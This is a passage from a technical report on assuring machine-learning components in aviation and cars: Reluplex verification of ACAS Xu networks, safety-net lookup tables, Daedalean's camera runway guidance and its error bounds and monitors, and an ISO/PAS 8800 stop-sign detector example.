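which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. With enough of these pieces, a question about a network can encode any 3-SAT problem. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is a result about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier.

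### What the solver proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Given four hours for each question, the best of the five answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. They then checked ten harder properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
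|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
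| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a particular region | 1 for each | Proved | 6 to 50 hours each |

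Counting each network separately, the solver produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on 5 checks. In one counterexample, the network disagreed with the original table, as it had in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Reluplex could also prove that small disturbances to a particular input would not change the advice. Proving this for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network, and Reluplex could do it only for small networks.

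Many later tools give up exactness for speed. They calculate a range in which each unit's output must lie, and use each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's. In the crudest version, for heights from 30 to 39 centimetres, the three units of the fuel network have ranges of 30 to 39, 10 to 19 and 0 to 9, so the estimate must lie between 240 and 960 kilograms. The true estimate is 600 at every height in that range, so the result is correct but too wide to prove even that the estimate stays below 700. Better tools get narrower ranges by keeping track of how the units depend on each other.

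In 2023 Cofer listed several verification tools that had done well in a competition called VNN-COMP. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison from the same year, on collision-avoidance networks, in which no tool was both scalable and complete, meaning certain to reach an answer given enough time. In 2026 they judged that formal methods give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to show that a network agrees with its table everywhere. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the exact method to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as the sign that the technique could work on real-world networks.

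### What a proof leaves out

A solver checks only the properties that somebody writes down. The two proofs about an aircraft directly ahead would also succeed for a network that always advised a strong left turn. When 35 networks failed the second property in the table, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. This may be a good reason, but the researchers gave it only after the networks had failed. A certifier would want to know why the property had seemed right, and whether a drone that keeps turning creates problems for anyone else.

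Someone also has to choose the inputs for which a proof holds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that EASA expects developers to define an ODD for the network itself but does not tell them how. For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues found that some researchers list only the ranges of the network's inputs, while others include the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two kinds of definition as equivalent for their purposes. The difference matters more when checking whether two aircraft actually miss each other.

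Rounding is another gap. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. The aircraft's computer may also round differently from the one used to train and verify the network. If two advisories have almost the same score, a change in the last digit can change which one the network recommends. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to show that converting a model for the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour, and that the planned aviation standard requires this check on the integrated system or software.

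Each proof also covers only one piece of advice at one moment. The system updates its advice about once a second, and because the previous advice determines which of the 45 networks comes next, a single encounter can use several of them. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advice, how quickly the drone turns and what the other aircraft does. Katz and colleagues left this behaviour, which engineers call closed-loop, for future work. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved some closed-loop safety properties in 2019 for simplified open-source versions of the system.

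Engineers can also check a network's advice during the flight, which is called run-time assurance. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a program predicted where both aircraft would go under a network's avoidance plan and under a backup planner's, then chose between the plans. The engineers also tried it with a deliberately defective network. The FAA asks why the backup is not the main system in such designs if it guarantees safe behaviour. The backup may be safe but inefficient, for example because it turns away too early or too far. If it has no such drawback, the network adds complexity for little benefit.

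### Safety nets

Engineers can use a simpler method to deal with errors when a network copies a table. They run the network at every grid point and compare its advice with the original table's. Wherever the two differ, they store the correct advice in a smaller table. In flight, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a safety net.

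The fuel network is right at 22 of the whole-centimetre heights from 0 to 100 and wrong at the other 79, so the safety net would store the correct mass for those 79. At 30 centimetres the system would then report 300 kilograms, and the alert would come on. The system gives correct results even with a bad network, but it needs a bigger table.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

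| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the networks alone are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The researchers trained the networks on every grid point and kept none back for testing. This is acceptable here because the networks are meant to memorise the data, and the engineers check every point anyway. In most projects it would be a serious mistake, because it would hide overfitting. In its guidance, EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful, but on the grid the combined system makes no errors.

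The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the software rounds each measurement to the nearest point, whereas the original table interpolates between points. HCAS has a grid point for every 9 degrees of bearing, so the software can treat another aircraft as up to 4.5 degrees away from its measured direction. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, from 2021, avoided this problem. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check the network across each whole box. However, they considered only one pair of aircraft speeds, and only the moment when vertical separation had already been lost.

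The memory saving is also less certain than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB (about 4 billion bytes) that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte of advice for each would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the one-byte list.

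A safety net might save far more memory on the full system, because the size of the networks would matter less there. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu problem would have about 1.2 billion grid points, roughly 20,000 times as many as in HCAS. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to predict the size of a certified system. Nobody has yet shown how often a network would be wrong on a grid of that size.

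The method can cover a network if engineers can list all its inputs on a reasonably fine grid and look up or calculate the right output for each. The cruise-level function might qualify, since Collins could run the original algorithm at every grid point before the aircraft flies. A network that looks for a runway in camera images meets neither condition, because there are far too many possible images to list and no reference algorithm to calculate the right outputs.

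## Camera-based runway guidance and the attempt to bound its errors

Daedalean, a Swiss company, has built a system that guides small aircraft towards a runway using a camera as its only external sensor. Engineers have to test the system on a sample of labelled pictures and infer from the results how it will perform on all the pictures it processes in use.

EASA and the FAA both used the system to work out what such an argument would need. EASA and Daedalean made it the running example in their March 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA described the report as a first major step in defining learning assurance, its term for the planned actions that show developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The FAA then sponsored a year of further work and sent observers on the test flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing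 Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is Daedalean's own account of that project.

### From a picture to a position

The camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second. One network finds runways in them, and ordinary software follows each runway from picture to picture. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the system crops the picture to the area around it, shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network. The second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture, such as the angle between its sides and the point where they would meet. Ordinary software turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation, and a filter smooths the results.

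A single picture does not show scale, because a wide runway far away looks like a narrow one nearby. The software therefore looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database lists a 30-metre runway as 28.5 metres wide, every distance estimate is 5 percent too short, so 2,000 metres becomes 1,900. The height estimate is also 5 percent too low, but the estimated angle of descent is still right because it depends only on the ratio of height to distance. Balduzzi and colleagues saw this pattern on a test approach and traced it to a slightly wrong width in the database.

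The system gives guidance only from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of more than 4 kilometres. Daedalean considered using it as a display for a pilot and as input to an autopilot on an aircraft with no pilot.

### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean turned the V of conventional development into a W. The first descent leads from the requirements through the data to training. The middle peak is a test of the trained model, the second descent puts the model on the aircraft's computer, and the last climb repeats the tests there. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the expanded edition of a second joint report, list these stages:

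| Stage | What developers do | What it adds to the V-model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Write requirements for the system and the ML component | Requirements for the data |
| Data management | Collect and label separate training, validation and test data | Data in place of detailed software requirements |
| Learning process management | Choose performance measures, targets and candidate models | Targets fixed before training starts |
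| Model training | Train models and compare them on the validation data | Training in place of hand-written rules |
| Learning process verification | Run the chosen model on the test data and study its errors | A test of the model before anyone implements it |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | A distinction between the trained model and the one that flies |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted model, its speed and its fit with other software | Evidence that conversion did no harm |
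| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data match the requirements and that test data stayed out of training | An audit of the data and how developers used them |
| Requirements verification | Test the component and system against their requirements | Nothing new |

Daedalean's requirements for the second network included recognising runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, in images with a brightness between 30 and 140. Engineers can use such requirements to decide which pictures to collect, but the requirements do not describe what a runway looks like.

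The company gathered pictures at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People labelled more than 200,000 of them, which took about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. Engineers added 30,000 computer-generated images, then cropped, rotated and recoloured the training pictures to make about 100 million examples. They stored every file with a digital fingerprint of the files it came from, so they could trace a trained network back to particular flights, which restores part of the traceability that networks lack.

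To verify the learning process, the engineers looked at the pictures with the largest errors. Most showed runways that were very far away or very close. In one, the network was right and the human label was wrong. The engineers also blurred parts of the pictures to find out what the network relied on. Blurring the runway almost always increased the errors more than blurring the background did, although the network also used the horizon.

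Daedalean did not assemble a labelled test set, so the project lacked the most important evidence in the W-shaped process. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still in design and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They instead used the validation data, which the developers had already used to choose between models. The flight computer also used a graphics processor and experimental software that was not intended to meet DO-178C, so the second half of the W remained largely untried.

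### Good flights, weaker results on new runways

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 made two flights in Florida with the system on board. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches and conclude that the system performed well. On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way, though GPS is accurate only to about 10 metres.

The failures are more informative:

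- On two of four approaches to a runway absent from the training data, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. It registered high uncertainty and gave no guidance.
- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the computer could run the first network only every 1.4 seconds.
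- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The light was by then outside the operating limits.

On another runway that was new to the network, the system worked on all three approaches, despite severe glare. These cases are too few to estimate how often it fails on new runways, but the validation data show the risk more clearly. The table shows errors in one of the six numbers, the distance in pixels to the near end of the runway. The last column shows how often the true value lay within one standard deviation of the estimate, which should be about 68 percent of the time if the network's uncertainty estimates are correct.

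| Validation pictures | Median error (pixels) | 95 percent of errors are below (pixels) | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from the same flights as the training data | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approach at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approach in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approach at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

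On new runways, the network's typical error was about eleven times larger than on random pictures, and it greatly understated its uncertainty. The first row alone therefore makes the network look much better than it was. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that the network had memorised features of the runways it was trained on, and they call for more data, a simpler network or more variation in training.

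### How many test pictures are enough

Suppose engineers count an output as an error whenever it misses the true position by more than some tolerance. Let p be the true error rate in use, and q the error rate on n test pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the margin that the engineers will accept. For 95 percent confidence, they set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n:

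n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) requires about 18,400 pictures (n). A margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.8 million, because making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many pictures.

The formula does not depend on the network's design or number of weights, but it does require engineers to fix the network before they see the test results. If they test 100 finished networks and want the margin to hold for all of them, they must replace ln(40) with ln(4,000), which raises the number of pictures to about 41,500, still a manageable number. A guarantee from the training data alone is harder to get, because training searches through an enormous number of possible networks for one that does well on those same pictures.

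A bound that holds for whichever network the training produces has to account for every network it could produce. Each of Daedalean's networks for the second step has about 2.25 million weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are 2^72,000,000 possible networks. By the same calculation, a margin of one percentage point requires about 250 billion pictures. With 200,000 pictures, the margin is more than 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

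Newer bounds use facts about the particular trained network, such as how far engineers can compress it. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed accuracy of just over 5 percent on ImageNet for a network whose measured accuracy was 65 percent. They recommend relying on large evaluation datasets for guarantees and using the other bounds mainly to look for signs of overfitting.

### Why video makes the sample smaller

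Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the test pictures are independent, and successive video frames are not. If the network misjudges a runway in one frame, it will probably misjudge it a sixth of a second later. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and produces 540 frames, so 34 approaches supply about 18,400 pictures. In the worst case, all the frames of an approach are right or wrong together, and the engineers have only 34 independent observations. The margin is then 23 percentage points instead of one. To restore the one-point margin, they would need 18,400 approaches, or about 460 hours of video with a runway in view, instead of 51 minutes.

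The real figure lies somewhere in between, but even separate approaches may not be independent if they lead to the same runway. The results on new runways suggest that the number of different runways matters a great deal, and Daedalean had pictures from only 14 airports. The system's filter does not solve this problem, because it can average out errors that vary from frame to frame but not errors that persist through the approach.

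Daedalean's example of a bound relies heavily on such assumptions. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated what a million test pictures would establish if the errors were normally distributed and matched those on the validation data. For each of the six numbers, the average error, measured in units of the network's reported uncertainty, would be known to within about 0.03. The chance that the test set was unrepresentative enough for any of these limits to fail would be one in ten million. They estimated that collecting and labelling the pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, plus six weeks of work by 20 people.

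But 46 hours is only about 1,850 approaches, and the calculation treats the million frames as independent. The errors also departed from the normal distribution mostly at the extremes, where the dangerous ones are. The engineers left one runway out of the example because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, and the bound would not protect a user who lands on such a runway.

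Even a perfect sample supports conclusions only about the conditions it came from, as with the fuel model tested in a cool hangar. Suppose a network is wrong on 1 percent of pictures in high sun and 30 percent in low sun, and engineers test it only in high sun. The measured error rate will be close to 1 percent however many pictures they use. If a tenth of landings take place in low sun, the true rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 percent. Engineers can't detect this difference from the test results alone, so they have to show separately that the test data match the conditions of use.

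EASA started a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to look for methods that developers could use for these problems. Airbus Protect, the software company Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE studied how to assess whether data are complete and representative, quantify how well models generalise, and verify robustness. According to EASA, they tried promising methods on toy problems and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding drone collisions with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft for maintenance from images. Their final report in May 2024 recommended a general development procedure for putting the W-shaped process into practice.

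That is a research recommendation, and EASA would still have to adopt methods as accepted means of compliance. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA describes its objectives as guidance that is usable but not yet definitive or detailed. It planned to complete the means of compliance using MLEAP, experience from certification projects and the coming industry standard.

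### Monitors for unfamiliar pictures

Since an error bound doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, engineers want the system to recognise them and stop giving guidance. Recognising them is called out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that checking whether a system is inside its operational design domain (ODD) is not enough. For a car built for Europe, a monitor that only checks whether the car is in Europe will rule out Chinese traffic signs, which are outside the ODD. It will miss the problem of a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD but which the network may have had too few examples to learn.

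Daedalean designed two kinds of monitor. One uses ordinary software to check the aircraft's rough position and the picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness. The other uses four copies of the second network, each trained from different random starting weights. Each copy gives an estimate and a variance expressing its uncertainty. The monitor adds the average of these variances to the variance of the four estimates. Suppose each copy reports a variance of 1 for an angle. If the copies estimate 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If they estimate 4, 10, 10 and 16 degrees, the total is 1 + 18 = 19, and the monitor can reject the picture.

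Balduzzi and colleagues tested this second monitor on runway pictures from the validation data and on pictures without a runway that the first network had wrongly selected in flight. At the threshold they chose, the monitor accepted 96.4 percent of the runway pictures, and 98.6 percent of the pictures it accepted showed a runway. With a looser threshold, it accepted 99.1 percent of the runway pictures, but only 87.6 percent of the pictures it accepted showed a runway. Most of the runway pictures that the monitor wrongly rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close.

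This is good evidence that the monitor can catch one common mistake, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle fog, a dirty lens or an unusual runway. The precision figures would also change with the proportion of false detections in use. The monitor was switched off during the Florida flights because Daedalean had not finished it. A harder problem is that the four copies share a design and training data, so they may all give the same wrong answer. Their reported uncertainty tended to be too large on the validation data as a whole, but the results for new runways show that it can be far too small in the cases where it must be large for the monitor to work.

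### Airport signs at Levels D and C

At lower assurance levels, developers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing where the network enters the ordinary development process. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* proposes that engineers train the network during system design, before software development begins, and then give it to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. The programmers can implement the network exactly because it consists of simple arithmetic, and testers check the result against written requirements for the whole function. Nobody can trace the weights to those written requirements, but at Level D the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

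Developers could instead classify the weights as a data file that the software loads, like a configuration table. DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is impossible for a large network.

The same research group applied the approach to a network that finds and reads airport signs, and argued that the system could meet the Level D objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Dmitriev and colleagues, extended the case study to Level C, using two dissimilar networks and additional controls on the data. Aviation guidelines can allow two independent parts to have a lower level than the function they perform together, because both must fail before the function does.

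The benefit of using two networks depends on their making different mistakes. If each misreads one sign in 100 and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one sign in 10,000. If a tenth of each network's mistakes have a cause that makes both misread the sign, such as glare, both are wrong on about one in 1,000. Different designs make shared mistakes less likely, but the two networks may still be trained on similar pictures. The sign studies are research exercises that show a possible way to meet the standards, not a certified product.

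Researchers are still developing safety arguments for higher levels. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, examined a hypothetical system in which networks use pictures from three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assumed the system was Level A. Because existing standards may not be adequate for it, they based the safety argument on the Overarching Properties. They consider the approach promising but say it needs more work to be robust and practical.

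### The first European applications

The Daedalean product closest to market was its traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft, rather than its landing system. AIN, an aviation news service, reported that the avionics maker Avidyne had teamed up with Daedalean to offer the detector as PilotEye, for existing light aircraft and new designs such as air taxis. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected an even earlier application in runway overrun alerting, which warns pilots that they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Dubois thought both were possible within 12 months. It is unclear whether EASA had approved either by December 2026.

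## A stop-sign detector under the automotive AI standard

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a framework for carmakers using machine learning. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a developer might apply it to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body. The example illustrates a method rather than documenting a real product, but it goes from a hazard on the road to test results on a network, so readers can check each step.

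### Three standards for one camera

Suppose a self-driving car drives through a stop sign. If a broken circuit froze the camera picture, the cause was a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. If low sun hid the sign while the camera and computer worked as designed, ISO 21448 applies. It covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. This fills the gap that Salay and colleagues found in 2017, when ISO 26262 was limited to harm from malfunctions.

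ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can rate the same event differently. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a hands-off steering feature meant only for motorways. On an ordinary road near a motorway, the car misjudges its location and offers to steer, and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, the hazard is too rare and too easy to control to get even the lowest ASIL. But ISO 21448 requires further analysis of the risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

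ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Developers still do the hazard analysis under the other standards. ISO/PAS 8800 then covers the model's requirements, datasets, testing, monitoring in use, and an assurance argument that ties the evidence together.

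### From missed signs to 95 percent of frames

The chain begins with the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Hawkins assumes that an analysis under ISO 26262 has produced this number, but doesn't give it. ISO 21448 would be the more natural source, since a network can miss a sign without malfunctioning. Dividing the allowed misses by the number of stop signs along those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. If the car may miss one sign and passes 500, that chance is 1 in 500.

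The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, and ordinary software combines the network's answers before the car acts. Engineers work out how many detections that software needs, and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The network detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
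- Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Position matters because a car on the motorway could brake for a sign meant for cars leaving it. The 80-metre limit leaves out distant signs, which the car can safely miss for the moment. *The missing link* (2021) similarly notes that failing to detect a near vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless.

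The first requirement does not limit how many signs the car misses. Suppose the car approaches 20 signs at 30 miles per hour, and its camera takes 10 pictures a second. The last 80 metres take 6 seconds, so the network gets 60 frames of each sign, or 1,200 in all. To meet the requirement, the network must be right in 1,140 of them.

| Frames in which the network detects the sign | Total | Result |
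|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 for every sign | 1,140 (95%) | The car sees all 20 signs in good time |
| All 60 for 18 signs, only the last 30 for the other 2 | 1,140 (95%) | The car sees 2 signs only from 40 metres |
| All 60 for 19 signs, none for the other | 1,140 (95%) | The car never sees 1 sign |

A car braking gently from 30 miles per hour, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 45 metres to stop, so in the second case it has to brake harder than planned. In the third case, the detector misses 1 sign in 20, which is 25 times the limit of 1 in 500.

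Errors in different frames are correlated, as in the runway videos, because a faded sign is faded in every frame. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 60 frames would be 0.05⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸.

Developers can fix this by counting signs instead of frames, or by limiting how long errors may last. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) criticises frame-by-frame metrics for ignoring the relations between frames, and gives the example of a rule that an object be classified properly in at least 4 out of 5 frames. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) limits the length of errors in a lane-keeping system. The probability that the car's estimate of its position in the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a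 row must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

That kind of requirement is better, but setting its numbers still takes judgement. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that the network needs an accuracy of at least 0.973 if errors tend to persist. After considering test results and the car's other safeguards, they settled on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors.

Hawkins's second requirement could mean either that the network may report a nonexistent sign in up to 1 percent of frames, or that it must never report one with more than 99 percent confidence. On the first reading, the network could make 360 false detections an hour if the camera takes 10 frames a second. Whether the car brakes for them depends on how many detections the decision software requires before braking, and whether the false ones occur close together.

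### One score for three requirements

Machine-learning engineers need targets they can measure while they train a network. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, an earlier York paper, says that translating a stop-sign safety requirement into such targets is challenging and rarely discussed in a traceable way. Hawkins replaces all three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

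To calculate this score, testers first decide which detections count as correct. They compare the box the network draws around a sign with the correct box, and divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the network's box is 8 pixels too far to one side, they share 1,280 pixels and cover 1,920, a ratio of 0.67. With a minimum of 0.5, a common choice, the detection counts as correct.

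Testers then calculate precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of signs that the network finds. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and testers count only the detections that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually means that the network finds more signs but raises more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of this score over object classes and, in some versions, over several overlap limits.

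A score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95 percent of frames. Suppose a network finds the sign in 92 percent of frames, never finds it in the rest, and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the curve ends, so it scores 0.92 and passes even though it falls short of the 95 percent requirement. Another network finds the sign in 96 percent of frames with a steady precision of 0.93. It meets the requirement but scores 0.89 and fails.

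The score is also a poor guide to false alarms, because precision depends on the share of test pictures that contain a sign. Suppose a network detects 95 percent of signs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of pictures without one. In a test with 1,000 pictures of each kind, 950 of its 960 detections are correct, or 99 percent. On a road where one frame in 200 shows a stop sign, there are 199,000 frames without a sign for every 1,000 with one, and 950 of the network's 2,940 detections are correct, or 32 percent. Hawkins does warn against balancing verification data the way developers balance training data.

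Position is the hardest of the three to recover from the score, which measures overlap in pixels. Suppose the car judges a sign's distance from the size of its box. A sign 80 metres away fills 10 by 10 pixels, and the network draws a 9 by 9 box around the same centre. The overlap is 0.81, which is easily good enough, but the car would place the sign at 80 ÷ 0.9 = 89 metres. Unless another sensor corrects it, the error is 9 metres, and the requirement allows only 1.2.

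Hawkins requires developers to justify the link between overlap and distance by showing that any box that fails the overlap limit also fails the distance limit. But to establish safety, they need to show the converse, that any box that fails the distance limit also fails the overlap limit. The 9-pixel box is a counterexample because it fails the distance limit but passes the overlap limit.

Developers could keep the requirements separate. Shahbeigi and colleagues did so for lane detection, requiring a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and a separate limit on position errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds to the evidence that a good general score can mislead. It finds that gains on conventional benchmarks may not carry over to safety-oriented measures. For instance, overestimating the distance to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it.

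### German pictures for British roads

The network has to reach 0.90 in all the conditions the car is meant to handle. Hawkins's simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The data requirements cover four properties. Relevance means that the data match the place where the detector will be used and the equipment it will use. Accuracy means that the labels are right. Balance concerns how many examples each class has, and completeness concerns how well the data cover different conditions.

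| Property | Requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Pictures represent those from the car's own camera | Use a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Remove irrelevant signs from German pictures |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Train the people who label, and check random samples |
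| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and use fewer speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Pictures of every viable combination of conditions | Add synthetic pictures where real ones are too few |

The original collection has about 52,000 pictures in 43 classes, all from German roads. Developers can remove German signs that Britain does not use, but the collection will still lack British signs that Germany does not use. This may matter little for stop signs, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But British traffic keeps left, so the sign usually appears on the other side of the picture. False alarms also depend on everything else the camera sees, such as trees and advertising boards. Hawkins's checks cover the camera and the types of sign, but not the surroundings.

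Merging the wildlife warnings is sensible if the car would react the same way to all of them, but it does not meet a requirement for equal numbers of every sign. The developers should change the requirement and record why, because otherwise the argument contains a false claim.

The collection has too few pictures to meet the completeness requirement. If the classes were equal in size, there would be about 1,200 pictures of stop signs for 1,728 combinations of conditions. Some combinations are not viable, such as strong glare in thick fog, but many of the others would have one picture or none. Developers also set aside a fifth of each class for internal tests, which would be about 240 pictures of stop signs. By the formula used for runway pictures, 240 independent pictures are enough to estimate an error rate only to within about 9 percentage points.

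### Synthetic weather and the haze limit

The developers start from a network that was part of an autonomous truck and train many versions of it. They keep the versions that pass the internal tests and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. The chosen network's internal score probably overstates its performance, since the developers used those tests to choose it.

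People who took no part in development therefore assemble a separate verification set. They include extra pictures of extreme conditions and of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Sahu and Carlan (2024) show the value of such pictures in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. They tested a stop-sign recogniser on a public collection of German signs, also with 43 classes, and its measured performance fell when they added pictures chosen to expose weaknesses.

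Many of Hawkins's difficult pictures are synthetic. The developers add fog with simple mathematical models and use generative AI for glare and rain, then check a random sample of the results. The verification team also alters real pictures when it cannot get the ones it needs. A person can judge whether a picture looks rainy, but not whether it affects the network as real rain would. If both teams use the same fog model, the network may learn to handle simulated fog but fail in real fog, and the independent tests would not reveal it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, say that developers who use synthetic data must validate the whole process that generates it and compare the results with real data.

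The verification team uses DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find how much haze the network can tolerate. The score stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. In a simple haze model, a level of 0.5 makes each pixel half original picture and half fog.

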